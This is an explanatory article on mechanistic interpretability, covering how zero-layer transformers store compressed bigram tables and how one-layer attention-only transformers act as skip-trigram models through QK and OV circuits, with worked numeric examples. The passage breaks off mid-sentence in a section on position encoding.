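# Bigram and Skip-Trigram Statistics in Zero- and One-Layer Attention-Only Transformers

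## Background: next-token prediction, attention heads and the simplest transformers

A bigram is a pair of adjacent words, and bigram statistics record how often each word follows each other word in a body of text. In a skip-trigram, the current word and a word somewhere earlier in the text together change the odds of a third word coming next. The two smallest kinds of transformer, the neural network behind today's large language models, run largely on these statistics. A transformer with no layers can only store bigram statistics, and one with a single attention layer comes close to a bigram table plus a set of skip-trigram rules. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) argued this in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, using algebra and the weights of small trained models. Much later work has examined how accurate the one-layer description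 is and how much either description reveals about models with dozens of layers.

### Predicting the next token

A language model predicts the next word from the words before it by giving a probability to every candidate. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one word from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

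A language model reads and predicts text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one, often with the preceding space attached. A fixed vocabulary lists every token the model can read or produce, about 50,000 of them in the models of Elhage and colleagues. Most common English words are single tokens. Rarer words may be split, and the split can depend on whether a space comes first. For example, " Ralph" in the middle of a sentence is one token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph becomes "R" and "alph".

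A transformer does arithmetic on vectors, so it first turns each token into one. The embedding matrix $W_E$ has a column for every token in the vocabulary, and embedding a token means looking up its column. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has a row for every token, and multiplying the final vector by $W_U$ gives each token a score, called its logit. Because $W_E$ takes in the current token and $W_U$ scores the next one, $W_U$ does not undo $W_E$, despite its name.

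Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, that token is about 2.7 times as probable, whatever the other logits are, so adding to a token's logit multiplies its odds.

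Training requires a measure of how wrong a prediction was, usually surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In the example above, the surprisal is $-\ln 0.44 \approx 0.82$ if "all" comes next and about 2.53 if "that" does. Cross-entropy loss is the average surprisal over a text. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8. Pretraining runs the model over billions of tokens and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the correct tokens.

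### Unigrams, bigrams, n-grams and skip-trigrams

Long before neural networks took over, people built language models by counting. The crudest count is the unigram, a single word taken without context: "the" is common in English and "refrigerator" is not, so a unigram model bets on "the" everywhere. A bigram model looks one word back. Jurafsky and Martin give real bigram counts from the Berkeley Restaurant Project, a now-defunct dialogue system that answered questions about restaurants. Here is part of their table, with the current word on the left and the next word along the top:

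| | want | to | eat | chinese | food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i | 827 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| want | 0 | 608 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| to | 0 | 4 | 686 | 2 | 0 |
| eat | 0 | 2 | 0 | 16 | 2 |
| chinese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82 |

The word "i" occurs 2,533 times in those 9,332 sentences, and "want" follows it 827 times, so the bigram probability of "want" after "i" is 827/2,533, or 0.33. Such a table reflects both grammar (a verb usually follows "to") and subject matter. Nearly half of the entries shown here are zero, and randomly chosen words would give even more zeros, because Jurafsky and Martin picked words that go together.

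An n-gram is a run of $n$ adjacent words, so "the water of" is a 3-gram, or trigram. A longer run carries more information about what comes next, but the counts quickly become sparse as $n$ grows. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs and 125 trillion triples, and nearly all of the triples will never appear in any corpus.

A skip-trigram captures more distant context without counting every long sequence. Elhage and colleagues adapted the term from "skip-gram", used in earlier work on word embeddings, and write the pattern as "A … B C". Suppose that "piano" appeared two sentences ago and the current word is "sheet". The next word is more likely to be "music" than it would be after "sheet" alone, where "metal" is a strong alternative. Here "piano" is the source token, "sheet" the destination token and "music" the out token. Unlike an ordinary trigram, whose three words are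 adjacent, a skip-trigram allows a gap of any length between the first word and the last two. The term also refers to a change in the out token's score, which need not match any count taken from the text.

### The residual stream and one attention head

Between embedding and unembedding, a transformer keeps one vector for each position in the text. Its layers don't replace that vector. Each one computes something from it and adds the result back, so at any depth the vector equals the original embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream, and the term has since reached the textbooks: Jurafsky and Martin use it to explain how a transformer block works. For a model with one attention layer, the sum fits on a line, as in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*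 (2025), a study of small models trained on a single grammatical puzzle:

$$x^{(1)} = x_{\text{embed}} + x_{\text{pos}} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{out}_h$$

The first term is the embedding of the current token, the second encodes its position in the text, and $\text{out}_h$ is what attention head $h$ adds. The model's last step multiplies this sum by $W_U$. Because this step is linear, each term contributes separately to every logit, so a one-layer model can be analyzed one term at a time.

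An ordinary transformer layer has two components. One is an MLP, or feed-forward network, which works on each position by itself. The other is attention, the only component that moves information between positions, and it consists of several heads that run side by side. At the position of the current token, one head does the following:

1. It multiplies the vector at the current position by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and the vector at every position so far, including the current one, by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The score of position $j$ is the dot product of the query with key $j$, divided by the square root of their length to keep the numbers in a manageable range. Later positions get no score, since they contain the answer.
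2. It puts the scores through softmax. The results are the attention weights, all positive and adding up to 1. This softmax runs over positions in the text, whereas the one at the end of the model runs over the vocabulary.
3. It multiplies the vector at each position by a third matrix, $W_V$, to get a value, and takes the average of the values, weighted by attention.
4. It multiplies that average by an output matrix $W_O$, which brings it back to the width of the residual stream, and adds the result to the stream at the current position.

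The softmax in step 2 makes positions compete for attention, because raising one position's score lowers the weights of all the others. For example, three positions with scores 2, 1 and 0 get attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the second score rises from 1 to 2, the weights become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The first token's score hasn't changed, but its weight has fallen by about 30 percent. A word that is irrelevant to the prediction can therefore weaken the effect of a relevant one.

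Textbooks usually concatenate the results of all the heads and multiply them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into blocks, one per head, and point out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own block and adding the outputs. The concatenated form runs faster, but the additive form is easier to reason about because it shows that heads within a layer do not affect one another.

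### The QK and OV circuits

Steps 1 and 2 settle where a head reads, and they involve only $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Steps 3 and 4 settle what it moves from there, by way of $W_V$ and $W_O$. In a model with one attention layer, the vectors that a head reads are token embeddings (with position set aside for the moment), so each half of the head becomes a table over tokens:

$$\text{QK circuit} = W_E^{T}\, W_Q^{T}\, W_K\, W_E \qquad\qquad \text{OV circuit} = W_U\, W_O\, W_V\, W_E$$

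Both tables have a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. In the QK circuit, the entry in row "sheet" and column "piano" is the attention score, before scaling, from the destination token "sheet" to the source token "piano". In the OV circuit, the entry in row "music" and column "piano" is the amount by which the logit of "music" changes if the head puts all of its attention on "piano". If the head puts half of its attention there, the change is half as large.

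The term "circuit" comes from interpretability research, which studies how neural networks work internally. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* describes a circuit as a part of a model that computes some interpretable features from earlier ones. As a special case, these features can be the model's inputs and outputs. The QK and OV circuits of a one-layer model fit this case because each relates tokens to tokens.

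*RoVE* (2026), a proposal for handling position inside attention, uses the names QK and OV more narrowly, for the inner products $W_Q^T W_K$ and $W_O W_V$ without the embedding and unembedding. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) describes the QK side as already readable, because anyone can plot where a head attends, and the OV side as opaque, because the coordinates of a value vector need not correspond to anything a person could name. That criticism is fair for a deep model but much weaker for a one-layer model, where the OV table maps tokens to tokens and every entry has a plain meaning. The difficulty in a one-layer model is the table's size, since a single OV table has 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

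### The smallest models, and what the 2021 paper left out

A zero-layer transformer embeds the current token and immediately unembeds it, so its logits come from the matrix product $W_U W_E$ and do not depend on earlier tokens. A one-layer attention-only transformer adds a layer of attention heads between these two steps and has no MLP. The product $W_U W_E$ remains as the direct path from the token embedding to the logits, and each head adds its own contribution to the logits.

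The example models of Elhage and colleagues typically have a residual stream of width 768 and 12 heads per layer, each using vectors of length 64. They process up to 2,048 tokens at a time. One attention layer has roughly 2.4 million weights, while the embedding matrix $W_E$ and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ have about 38 million each, so most of a one-layer model's weights are in these two matrices. GPT-3, a much larger model, has 96 layers, each with an MLP.

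Elhage and colleagues ultimately wanted to reverse engineer language models, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. They had a safety motive, because developers and users keep finding behaviors, some of them harmful, in models that finished training years earlier. A readable account of the computation might expose such behaviors sooner. Full-size models were too complicated to start with, so Elhage and colleagues studied models with two layers or fewer, hoping to find simple patterns and then look for the same patterns in larger models. They did not present the mathematics as new, crediting earlier work with deriving much of it, and saw their contribution as using it to read trained models.

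Dropping the MLPs is the most serious of the paper's three simplifications, since MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues left them out partly to study attention in isolation and partly because they had made little progress in understanding them. They called the omission a major weakness of the work.

Omitting biases, the constants that a layer adds to its result, makes very little difference. A model without biases can reproduce one that has them by keeping one coordinate fixed at 1, and in an attention-only model the biases mostly just add constants to the logits.

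The example models use layer normalization, which rescales each position's vector before a layer reads it, but the equations leave it out. Most of its steps are fixed linear operations that can merge into the neighboring weights. It also divides by the spread of the vector's entries, which changes with the text. This division is no obstacle for the attention layer of a one-layer model, because one can normalize every embedding in advance. The normalization before the unembedding still leaves one varying scale factor per position, which multiplies the direct path and all the heads equally.

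The models add their position signal only to the inputs of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, never to the residual stream. A token's position can therefore affect how much attention it gets, but the OV circuit has no access to position. The QK table above omits this signal, so for a head that attends mainly by position, such as one that always attends to the previous token, the table misses most of what determines where the head attends.

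Several kinds of evidence bear on how far these small models explain larger ones. Algebra yields identities that hold for any weights, but it does not show which weights training will find. Researchers can inspect a trained model to see which weights it learned, but they may notice mainly the entries that make sense to them. Proofs establish what one attention layer of a given size can and cannot compute, regardless of how it is trained. Models trained on a single artificial task let researchers check a mechanism from end to end, though ordinary text may not resemble that task. Studies of training show when each statistic enters the weights. Pruning and rule extraction are the methods applied directly to full language models. For instance, *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) reports that less than 0.2 percent of a language model's parameters can be enough for basic next-token predictions, and that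 those parameters are mostly in the first MLP layer, which the simplest models do not have.

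## The zero-layer model: a compressed table of bigram statistics

A zero-layer transformer has only two matrices, and one line of algebra gives everything it can compute. Write the current token $a$ as a vector $x_a$ with a 1 in place $a$ and 0 everywhere else, so that $W_E x_a$ is its embedding $e_a$. No layer adds anything to the residual stream, so $W_U$ receives $e_a$ unchanged, and the logits are

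$$z = W_U W_E\, x_a, \qquad\text{or for each next token } b:\quad z_b = u_b \cdot e_a$$

where $u_b$ is row $b$ of $W_U$. Column $a$ of the product $T = W_U W_E$ therefore lists the score of every possible next token after $a$.

The formula does not include earlier tokens, so after "sheet" the model gives "music" the same probability in a piano tutorial as in a steel catalogue. Some transformers add a position vector $p_i$ to the embedding, which gives each logit an extra term $u_b \cdot p_i$. A zero-layer model with this term could learn that certain tokens are more common near the start of a text, but the term would not depend on the current token.

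### The lowest possible loss

Let $P(b\mid a)$ be the share of occurrences of $a$ in the text that $b$ follows, and let $Q(b\mid a)$ be the probability the model gives. The average surprisal splits into two parts:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\log P(b\mid a) \;+\; \sum_a P(a)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid a)\big)$$

The first part is the entropy of the next token given the current one, which depends only on the text. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions that is never negative and is zero only when they agree. So the loss can't be lower than the entropy, and it equals the entropy only if the model reproduces the bigram probabilities.

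It doesn't have to reproduce their logarithms exactly, because a constant added to every logit cancels in the softmax. It is enough that

$$T_{ba} = \log P(b\mid a) + c_a$$

with any constant $c_a$ for each current token. The constant can differ from column to column but not from row to row, since a bonus for "Obama" in every column would change the predictions. One convenient choice makes each column average to zero. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, call the resulting values mean-centered logits.

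In the restaurant counts, "to" never follows "i". The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which finite weights cannot produce, so the model always assigns such pairs a small positive probability. Its loss on the training text can therefore approach the floor but never reach it. This helps on new text, where a raw table of counts gives infinite surprisal for any unseen pair.

### Squeezing the table into 768 dimensions

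With 50,000 tokens and a width of 768, the two matrices have 76.8 million weights in total. $T$ has 2.5 billion entries, about 33 times as many, so the model cannot set each entry separately. Every column of $T$ is a weighted sum of the same 768 columns of $W_U$, with weights given by the embedding $e_a$. $T$ therefore has rank at most 768, meaning that at most 768 of its columns are linearly independent.

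*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) shows how this limit affects a language model. A model can match the true distribution in every context only if its width is at least the smallest rank among all the tables that differ from the true log-probabilities only by a constant for each context. The constants add a matrix of rank 1, so choosing them well lowers the rank by at most 1. The paper also shows that this width is sufficient if the network can produce any vector for any context. A zero-layer model meets that condition because its only contexts are single tokens and each token has its own embedding.

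A vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the three tokens are equally common, and A is followed by B, B by C, and C by A, each with probability 0.8. The other two continuations of each token have probability 0.1 each. The entropy of the next token given the current one is 0.64 nats, compared with 1.10 nats for a uniform guess.

Width 2 is enough for an exact fit. The three embeddings can be unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with each token's output vector $u$ pointing in the same direction as the embedding of the token it usually follows, so $u_B$ lies along $e_A$. The dot product is then 1 for the usual successor and $-\tfrac12$ for the other two, a gap of 1.5. Odds of 8 to 1 require a gap of $\ln 8$, which we get by multiplying the dot products by $\ln 8 / 1.5 \approx 1.386$. The logits become 1.386, −0.693 and −0.693, their exponentials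 are 4, ½ and ½, and softmax returns 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The raw log-probability table has rank 3 here, but its mean-centered version has rank 2, and the construction reproduces the mean-centered version exactly.

At width 1, every vector is a single number, and the score of $b$ after $a$ is the product $u_b e_a$. If $e_a$ is positive, the token with the largest output number $u_b$ scores highest; if $e_a$ is negative, the token with the smallest does; if $e_a$ is zero, all three tie. The token with the middle output number can never score highest on its own, so the model cannot single out the right successor for one of the three tokens. The lowest loss at this width is about 0.82. If the tokens were not equally common, the loss would be lowest with the rarest token's successor in the middle.

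A bias on each logit would fix the ranking, since a larger bias for the middle successor ranks it first whenever $e_a$ is near zero. But that bias is equivalent to a second coordinate with the value 1 in every embedding, and the probabilities still aren't exactly right.

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that width 2 is enough to give the most likely next token its correct probability, to any precision, for a vocabulary of any size. The same geometry explains why: every point on a circle is the furthest out in its own direction, whereas a line segment has only two endpoints. Any number of output vectors can therefore lie on a circle, with each current token's embedding pointing at the output vector of its most likely successor. The embedding's length sets how confident the prediction is. But the rest of the distribution is generally wrong, because the next most likely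 tokens are always the top token's neighbors on the circle, regardless of how often they follow the current token in the text. And with 50,000 evenly spaced output vectors, the product of the embedding's length and the output vector's length would have to be about 260 million to make the top token eight times as probable as each neighbor.

So the question for a real vocabulary is how much of the table 768 dimensions can hold, and which parts they get wrong. Suppose that the score of $b$ after $a$ is off by a small amount $\delta_{ba}$. The mismatch term in the loss is then approximately

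$$\tfrac12 \sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\big(\delta_{ba} - \bar\delta_a\big)^2$$

where $\bar\delta_a$ is the average error after $a$, which softmax cancels. This is a weighted least-squares fit, and the weight of each entry is the frequency of the pair. Common pairs get accurate scores. The score of a pair that occurs once in a billion tokens can be badly wrong at almost no cost, provided that it isn't high enough to take noticeable probability from the others.

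### Word embeddings and the softmax bottleneck

Nothing about this compression is peculiar to transformers. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, found it in word2vec, then a popular program for turning words into vectors. Its training method shows a classifier a word $w$ with a context word $c$ from nearby in the text, along with $k$ random context words, and trains the dot product of the two vectors to tell real pairs from random ones. At the optimum, $e^{\vec w\cdot\vec c}$ equals the number of real pairs divided by the expected number of random ones. Taking logarithms gives

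$$\vec w\cdot\vec c = \log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)} - \log k$$

The fraction compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were independent, and its logarithm is their pointwise mutual information. The vectors therefore factorize a large table of co-occurrence statistics that is never explicitly built. For a related method, noise-contrastive estimation, the same derivation gives $\log P(w\mid c) - \log k$. If $c$ is the current token and $w$ the next, this is the zero-layer optimum with the constant fixed at $-\log k$.

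The derivation assumes vectors long enough to fit every entry. A 2019 reply, *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form*, reached the same factorization without that assumption. Levy and Goldberg noted that shorter vectors lead to a weighted fit that favors frequent pairs, and their measurements show how much the weighting matters. On 1.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 189,533 words and 15 random contexts per real one, word2vec came within 6 to 8 percent of the best possible value of its objective with vectors of 100 to 1,000 dimensions. They also set the table's negative entries to zero and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the best low-rank fit when every entry counts equally. The result was about 265 percent off the best possible value. Setting the entries to zero caused almost none of that error, so nearly all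 of it came from the unweighted low-rank fit.

Yang and colleagues were writing in 2017 about recurrent networks, then the dominant language models, with widths in the hundreds and vocabularies of up to about 100,000 words. They conjectured that the true log-probability table of a natural language has a very high rank because what follows a word depends so finely on context: "north" is likely to precede "korea" in an article on world politics but rarely does in a textbook on American history. This argument doesn't apply to a zero-layer model, which sees only the current token. Its bigram table has a different source of high rank, the thousands of names and set phrases in which one word strongly predicts the next. Yang and colleagues proposed averaging the outputs of several softmaxes, which removes the limit on rank and set records on two standard benchmarks. The single softmax nevertheless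 stayed in general use, and *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still describes the bottleneck as a partial limit on what models can express.

Godey and Artzi argue that the narrow output matrix harms learning more than expressiveness. During training, the error signal has one component for each token in the vocabulary, and it must pass back through $W_U$ to reach any other weights, including the embeddings. This step preserves only as many directions as the model has dimensions. In five families of language models, it removed between 95 and 99 percent of the signal's magnitude. To test whether this matters for something simple, they invented a language in which every text is a single symbol repeated. A zero-layer model of width 2 can represent this language's bigram table. They trained a transformer of width 576, with 106 million weights besides its embeddings, on 41 million tokens of the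 language. It learned well with small vocabularies but worse as the vocabulary grew, and at 131,072 symbols no learning rate they tried worked.

The compressed signal is a plausible cause, but this experiment also changes how often each symbol appears. The number of training tokens stays fixed, so each symbol appears about 40,000 times in the smallest vocabulary and only about 300 times in the largest. A second experiment varied the rank of the output matrix from 32 to 4,096 in models with the same layers and about 2 billion weights. The highest-rank model reached the lowest-rank model's final loss with about a sixteenth of the training data. This is strong evidence that rank matters in practice, though a lower rank limits both what the output can express and what the layers below can learn.

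Large models also have low-rank logits in a sense that their width doesn't explain. Golowich and colleagues built tables with one row for each opening text and one column for each combination of a continuation and a possible next token. Each entry is the mean-centered logit of that token after the opening and continuation. Width limits the rank of the part of the table with one fixed continuation, but not of the whole table. Yet low-rank matrices approximated the whole table well in a wide range of open models. The pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged early in pretraining. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) defines a model as having logit rank $d$ if no such table has a rank above $d$. By that definition, a zero-layer model of width 768 has a logit rank of at most 769, because the last token of any nonempty continuation alone determines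 the logits, making every row the same in those columns. In a large model, the opening still affects the logits after a continuation, so the low rank is a finding about what the model has learned.

### The direct path in larger models

In a transformer with layers, setting normalization aside, the logits are

$$z = W_U W_E\, x_a + W_U\,(\text{everything the layers added})$$

The first term, the direct path, still depends only on the current token. But the training loss now depends on the sum of the terms, so training no longer pushes the direct path to match the bigram table. Instead, it learns what the other terms don't supply. Suppose that after "Barack" the logit of "Obama" should be 9 higher than that of an ordinary word, and that the layers already raise the logits of all surnames by 4 because "Barack" is a first name. The direct path then has to add the remaining 5, for this pair only.

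Elhage and colleagues describe the term as a kind of remainder. In their models, it often seemed to represent pairs that general rules of grammar don't predict, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". But a head that attends to the current token, or an MLP such as the first one in the models of *Bigram Subnetworks*, can add the same bigram information, and the loss doesn't depend on which component adds it.

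Reading the direct path of a trained model is therefore risky. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study a one-layer model with an MLP, a width of 256 and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", predicting "E" after the token "IN". But in the table from tokens to logits, the largest entry for "IN" is "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Turner and colleagues attribute such entries to compression, because the vectors of 4,096 tokens have to share 256 dimensions and some pairs get high scores that no training example supports.

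The entry survives because it hardly ever matters. To measure how much an entry influences the predictions, they use half the variance it causes in the logits, weighted by the model's probabilities. For an entry of size $w$ that acts on the logit of token $j$, this comes to

$$\tfrac12\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is 1 when the current token is the one in question and 0 otherwise, and $p_j$ is the final probability of $j$. When other paths push $p_j$ close to zero, even a large $w$ has little effect. By this measure "utions" ranks about a thousand times below the strongest entries for "IN". Sorted by influence instead of size, the list begins with "T" and "E", both sensible continuations in capitals.

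The model predicts "E" because the direct path, attention and the MLP all give it a fairly high score, although none of them predicts it on its own. The direct path, which here includes a position signal, favors " Mrs", attention favors "ely" and the MLP favors "ATION". The largest entries of the direct path alone give a poor idea of what the model has learned about "IN".

### Tied embeddings

Many models save memory by using one matrix for both jobs, with $W_U = W_E^{T}$. The direct path is then

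$$T_{ba} = e_b\cdot e_a = T_{ab}$$

and the table is symmetric. "Barack" after "Obama" gets the same score as "Obama" after "Barack".

The free constant for each current token gives some slack, because equal scores in two columns can still stand for different probabilities. It isn't enough. An exact fit requires $\log P(b\mid a) + c_a = \log P(a\mid b) + c_b$ for every pair. With $g_a = e^{c_a}$ this becomes

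$$g_a\,P(b\mid a) = g_b\,P(a\mid b)$$

Summing both sides over $a$ gives $\sum_a g_a P(b\mid a) = g_b$. If every pair has nonzero probability, this equation holds only when $g_a$ is proportional to the overall frequency of token $a$. The condition then reduces to $P(a,b) = P(b,a)$, so a tied zero-layer model can be exact only for text in which every pair of tokens is equally common in both orders. English does not meet this condition. For example, the restaurant sentences contain "want to" 608 times and never contain "to want".

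Tying also favors repetition. A token's score for following itself is the squared length of its embedding. After the token with the longest embedding, no other token can score higher, so the most likely successor is always the same token again. The blog post *Why not tie embeddings?* argues that tying is a bad starting point for bigrams because most tokens are not followed by a copy of themselves.

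On the cycle from A to B to C, a tied model of any width can do no better than a uniform guess, which has a loss of 1.10, while an untied model of width 2 fits the bigram statistics exactly. The loss is a convex function of the table, so averaging a tied table over the three rotations of the cycle cannot raise the loss. The averaged table gives all pairs of different tokens the same score, and gives all repeated tokens a single score that is at least as high. Since a token follows itself only 10 percent of the time, the best such table makes all the scores equal.

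A deeper model can avoid this constraint, because its layers can turn the current token's vector toward that of the next before it reaches the output. The shared matrix still has to serve as both input and output matrix, and Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found that it comes to resemble an output matrix more than an input matrix. They compared two training runs of the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo, one tied and one untied. After the best linear alignment, the tied matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied model's output matrix and 0.53 with its input matrix. The bias appears to arise because training signals from the output side are much stronger early on, since amplifying those from the input side reduced it.

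Lopardo and colleagues also fitted a linear map with an offset to each layer's vectors, to see how closely it could reproduce the model's final prediction. At the input, the divergence was 9.2 bits for the tied model and 7.0 for the untied one. Symmetry alone can't explain that gap, because the fitted map can break it. Tying may not account for the whole gap either, because the two runs used different versions of the training data, though tied models also had higher early-layer divergence in two other comparisons they report.

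Developers tie the embeddings of small models mostly to save parameters. In the smallest GPT-2, the shared matrix has 38 million of the 124 million parameters, and a second one would make the model 31 percent larger. The saving is a smaller share of a larger model, and many large models have separate matrices. Qwen3 models have tied embeddings up to 4 billion parameters and separate ones from 8 billion upward. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 as untied.

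## The one-layer model: deriving skip-trigram tables from the weights

Putting a layer of attention heads between $W_E$ and $W_U$ lets earlier tokens affect the prediction. By multiplying out the model's equations, we can still write the logits as a sum of terms that each relate tokens to tokens. Elhage and colleagues used this sum to describe each head as a separate skip-trigram model.

### From layers to paths

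Let $t_j$ be the vector for the token at position $j$, with a single 1 like $x_a$ in the zero-layer model. The residual stream at position $i$ starts as the embedding $W_E t_i$. Head $h$ takes the embedding at every position up to $i$, multiplies it by $W_V^h$ and then by $W_O^h$, and adds up the results, weighted by the attention $A^h_{ij}$ from position $i$ to position $j$. If we write $W_{OV}^h$ for the product $W_O^h W_V^h$, the stream after the layer is

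$$x_i = W_E t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j\le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_j$$

The model's last step multiplies each term by $W_U$, so the logits are

$$z_i = \underbrace{W_U W_E}_{\text{direct path}} t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j\le i} A^h_{ij}\, \underbrace{W_U W_{OV}^h W_E}_{\text{OV circuit}}\, t_j$$

Each term corresponds to one path from input to output. The first path goes directly from the current token to the logits, and each of the others passes through a single head, so a model with 12 heads has 13 terms. No path passes through two heads, because heads in the same layer run in parallel. A second layer would add such paths. The input to its heads would also include the first layer's output, so their attention scores would depend on more than two tokens.

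The attention weights come from the other table. With $W_{QK}^h = W_Q^{h\,T} W_K^h$ and position left aside for now,

$$s^h_{ij} = \frac{t_i^T\, \big(W_E^T W_{QK}^h W_E\big)\, t_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad A^h_{ij} = \frac{e^{s^h_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i} e^{s^h_{ik}}}$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the head's query and key vectors, and the matrix in parentheses is the QK circuit.

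Wong (2025), in *Paying Attention to Facts*, writes the whole model as one equation of this form and notes that a table's rank cannot exceed the smallest dimension of any matrix in its product. In the models of Elhage and colleagues, this limit is 768 for the direct path and 64 for each of a head's two tables. About 79 million weights generate all 62.5 billion entries in a 12-head model's 25 tables. The heads' tables are therefore even more compressed than the bigram table of a zero-layer model.

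### One skip-trigram in numbers

Because each $t_j$ contains a single 1, it picks out one row or column of a table. A skip-trigram "A … B C" therefore combines the entry in row B, column A of a head's QK circuit with the entry in row C, column A of its OV circuit.

One skip-trigram in the trained models comes from LaTeX, a typesetting language in which the command `\lambda` prints the Greek letter λ. The token `$\` opens a formula and starts a command. When it is the current token and "lambda" appears earlier in the text, the head raises the logit of "lambda". The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

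Suppose that the text has four tokens, one of them "lambda", and that the last is `$\`. The QK entry in row `$\` and column "lambda" is 16, and dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ gives a score of 2. The other three positions, including the current one, score 0. The attention on "lambda" is then

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + 3} = \frac{7.39}{10.39} \approx 0.71$$

Suppose also that the OV entry in row "lambda" and column "lambda" is 3, and that the other three tokens have no effect on the logit of "lambda". The head then adds $0.71 \times 3 \approx 2.13$ to that logit, which multiplies the odds of "lambda" by $e^{2.13} \approx 8.4$ against any token whose logit the head does not change.

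Whether "lambda" becomes the top prediction also depends on the direct path. For example, after `$\` the direct path might give a logit of 3 to "frac", the command for a fraction, and a logit of 1 to "lambda". Without the head, "frac" would then be about 7.4 times as probable as "lambda". The head raises the logit for "lambda" to 3.13, which puts it slightly ahead.

The same two entries have a much smaller effect in a longer text. With 99 instead of three other positions at a score of 0, "lambda" gets only 7 percent of the attention, and the head raises its odds by 23 percent. "lambda" would need a score of about 5.5 to get 71 percent again. This dependence on the rest of the text is one reason the skip-trigram description is only approximate.

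### Holding the attention pattern fixed

The logits are not a linear function of the tokens, because the attention weights depend on the tokens through exponentials. Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which the model runs twice on the same input. Every attention weight is recorded in the first run and reused in the second. In the second run every $A^h_{ij}$ is therefore a constant, so $z_i$ is a sum of fixed matrices times the vectors $t_j$, and the logits are linear in the tokens.

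The effects of separate changes therefore add up. If we replace "lambda" with "sigma" in the four-token text while the attention weights stay frozen, the head's contribution changes by 0.71 times the difference between the OV columns of "sigma" and "lambda", whatever the other tokens are. In a normal run, the swap would also change the attention score, and softmax would then change the attention weights of all four positions. Wong draws the same distinction, describing the OV circuits and the direct path as linear operations and the QK circuit as more like a look-up table that fills in the attention weights.

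Researchers use frozen attention in much larger models too. Anthropic's attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how the features inside a model influence one another on a given text, hold the attention pattern constant so that those influences are linear. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions an Aunt Sally and later stops after the word "Aunt". The model predicted "Sally", and the graph correctly traced the prediction to the earlier "Sally". Because the attention pattern was frozen, however, the graph did not show why the heads had attended to that word rather than another.

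To fill the gap, Kamath and colleagues decomposed the attention scores. Before softmax, a score is linear in the destination vector and, separately, in the source vector. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. Two kinds of pair stood out in the Aunt Sally text. One made the heads favor names in general, and the other made them favor names of aunts and uncles. When they removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the source side, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally". In a one-layer model, ignoring position, each vector is one token's embedding, so the sum has a single term, the QK entry for the two tokens.

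### How position enters

The QK table leaves out the position vector $p_i$ that the example models add to the inputs of $W_Q$ and $W_K$. With that vector included, and with $e_i$ for the embedding at position $i$, the score before scaling becomes

$$(e_i + p_i)^T W_{QK}\,(e_j + p_j) = e_i^T W_{QK}\, e_j + e_i^T W_{QK}\, p_j + p_i^T W_{QK}\, e_j + p_i^T W_{QK}\, p_j$$

The first term is the entry in the QK table. The last term depends only on the two positions. If it is large, the head attends mainly by position. The middle terms mix tokens with positions. For example, they could make a particular token attend to the start of the text.

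It isn't obvious how a head can prefer the previous token, since "previous" refers to a different position each time. The solution uses the form of the position vectors, which consist of pairs $(\cos \alpha i, \sin \alpha i)$. Each pair is a point on a circle that advances by an angle $\alpha$ from one position to the next. Turning the point for position $i$ back by $\alpha$ gives the point for position $i-1$. $W_{QK}$ can include this rotation, and the pair then adds to the score a multiple of

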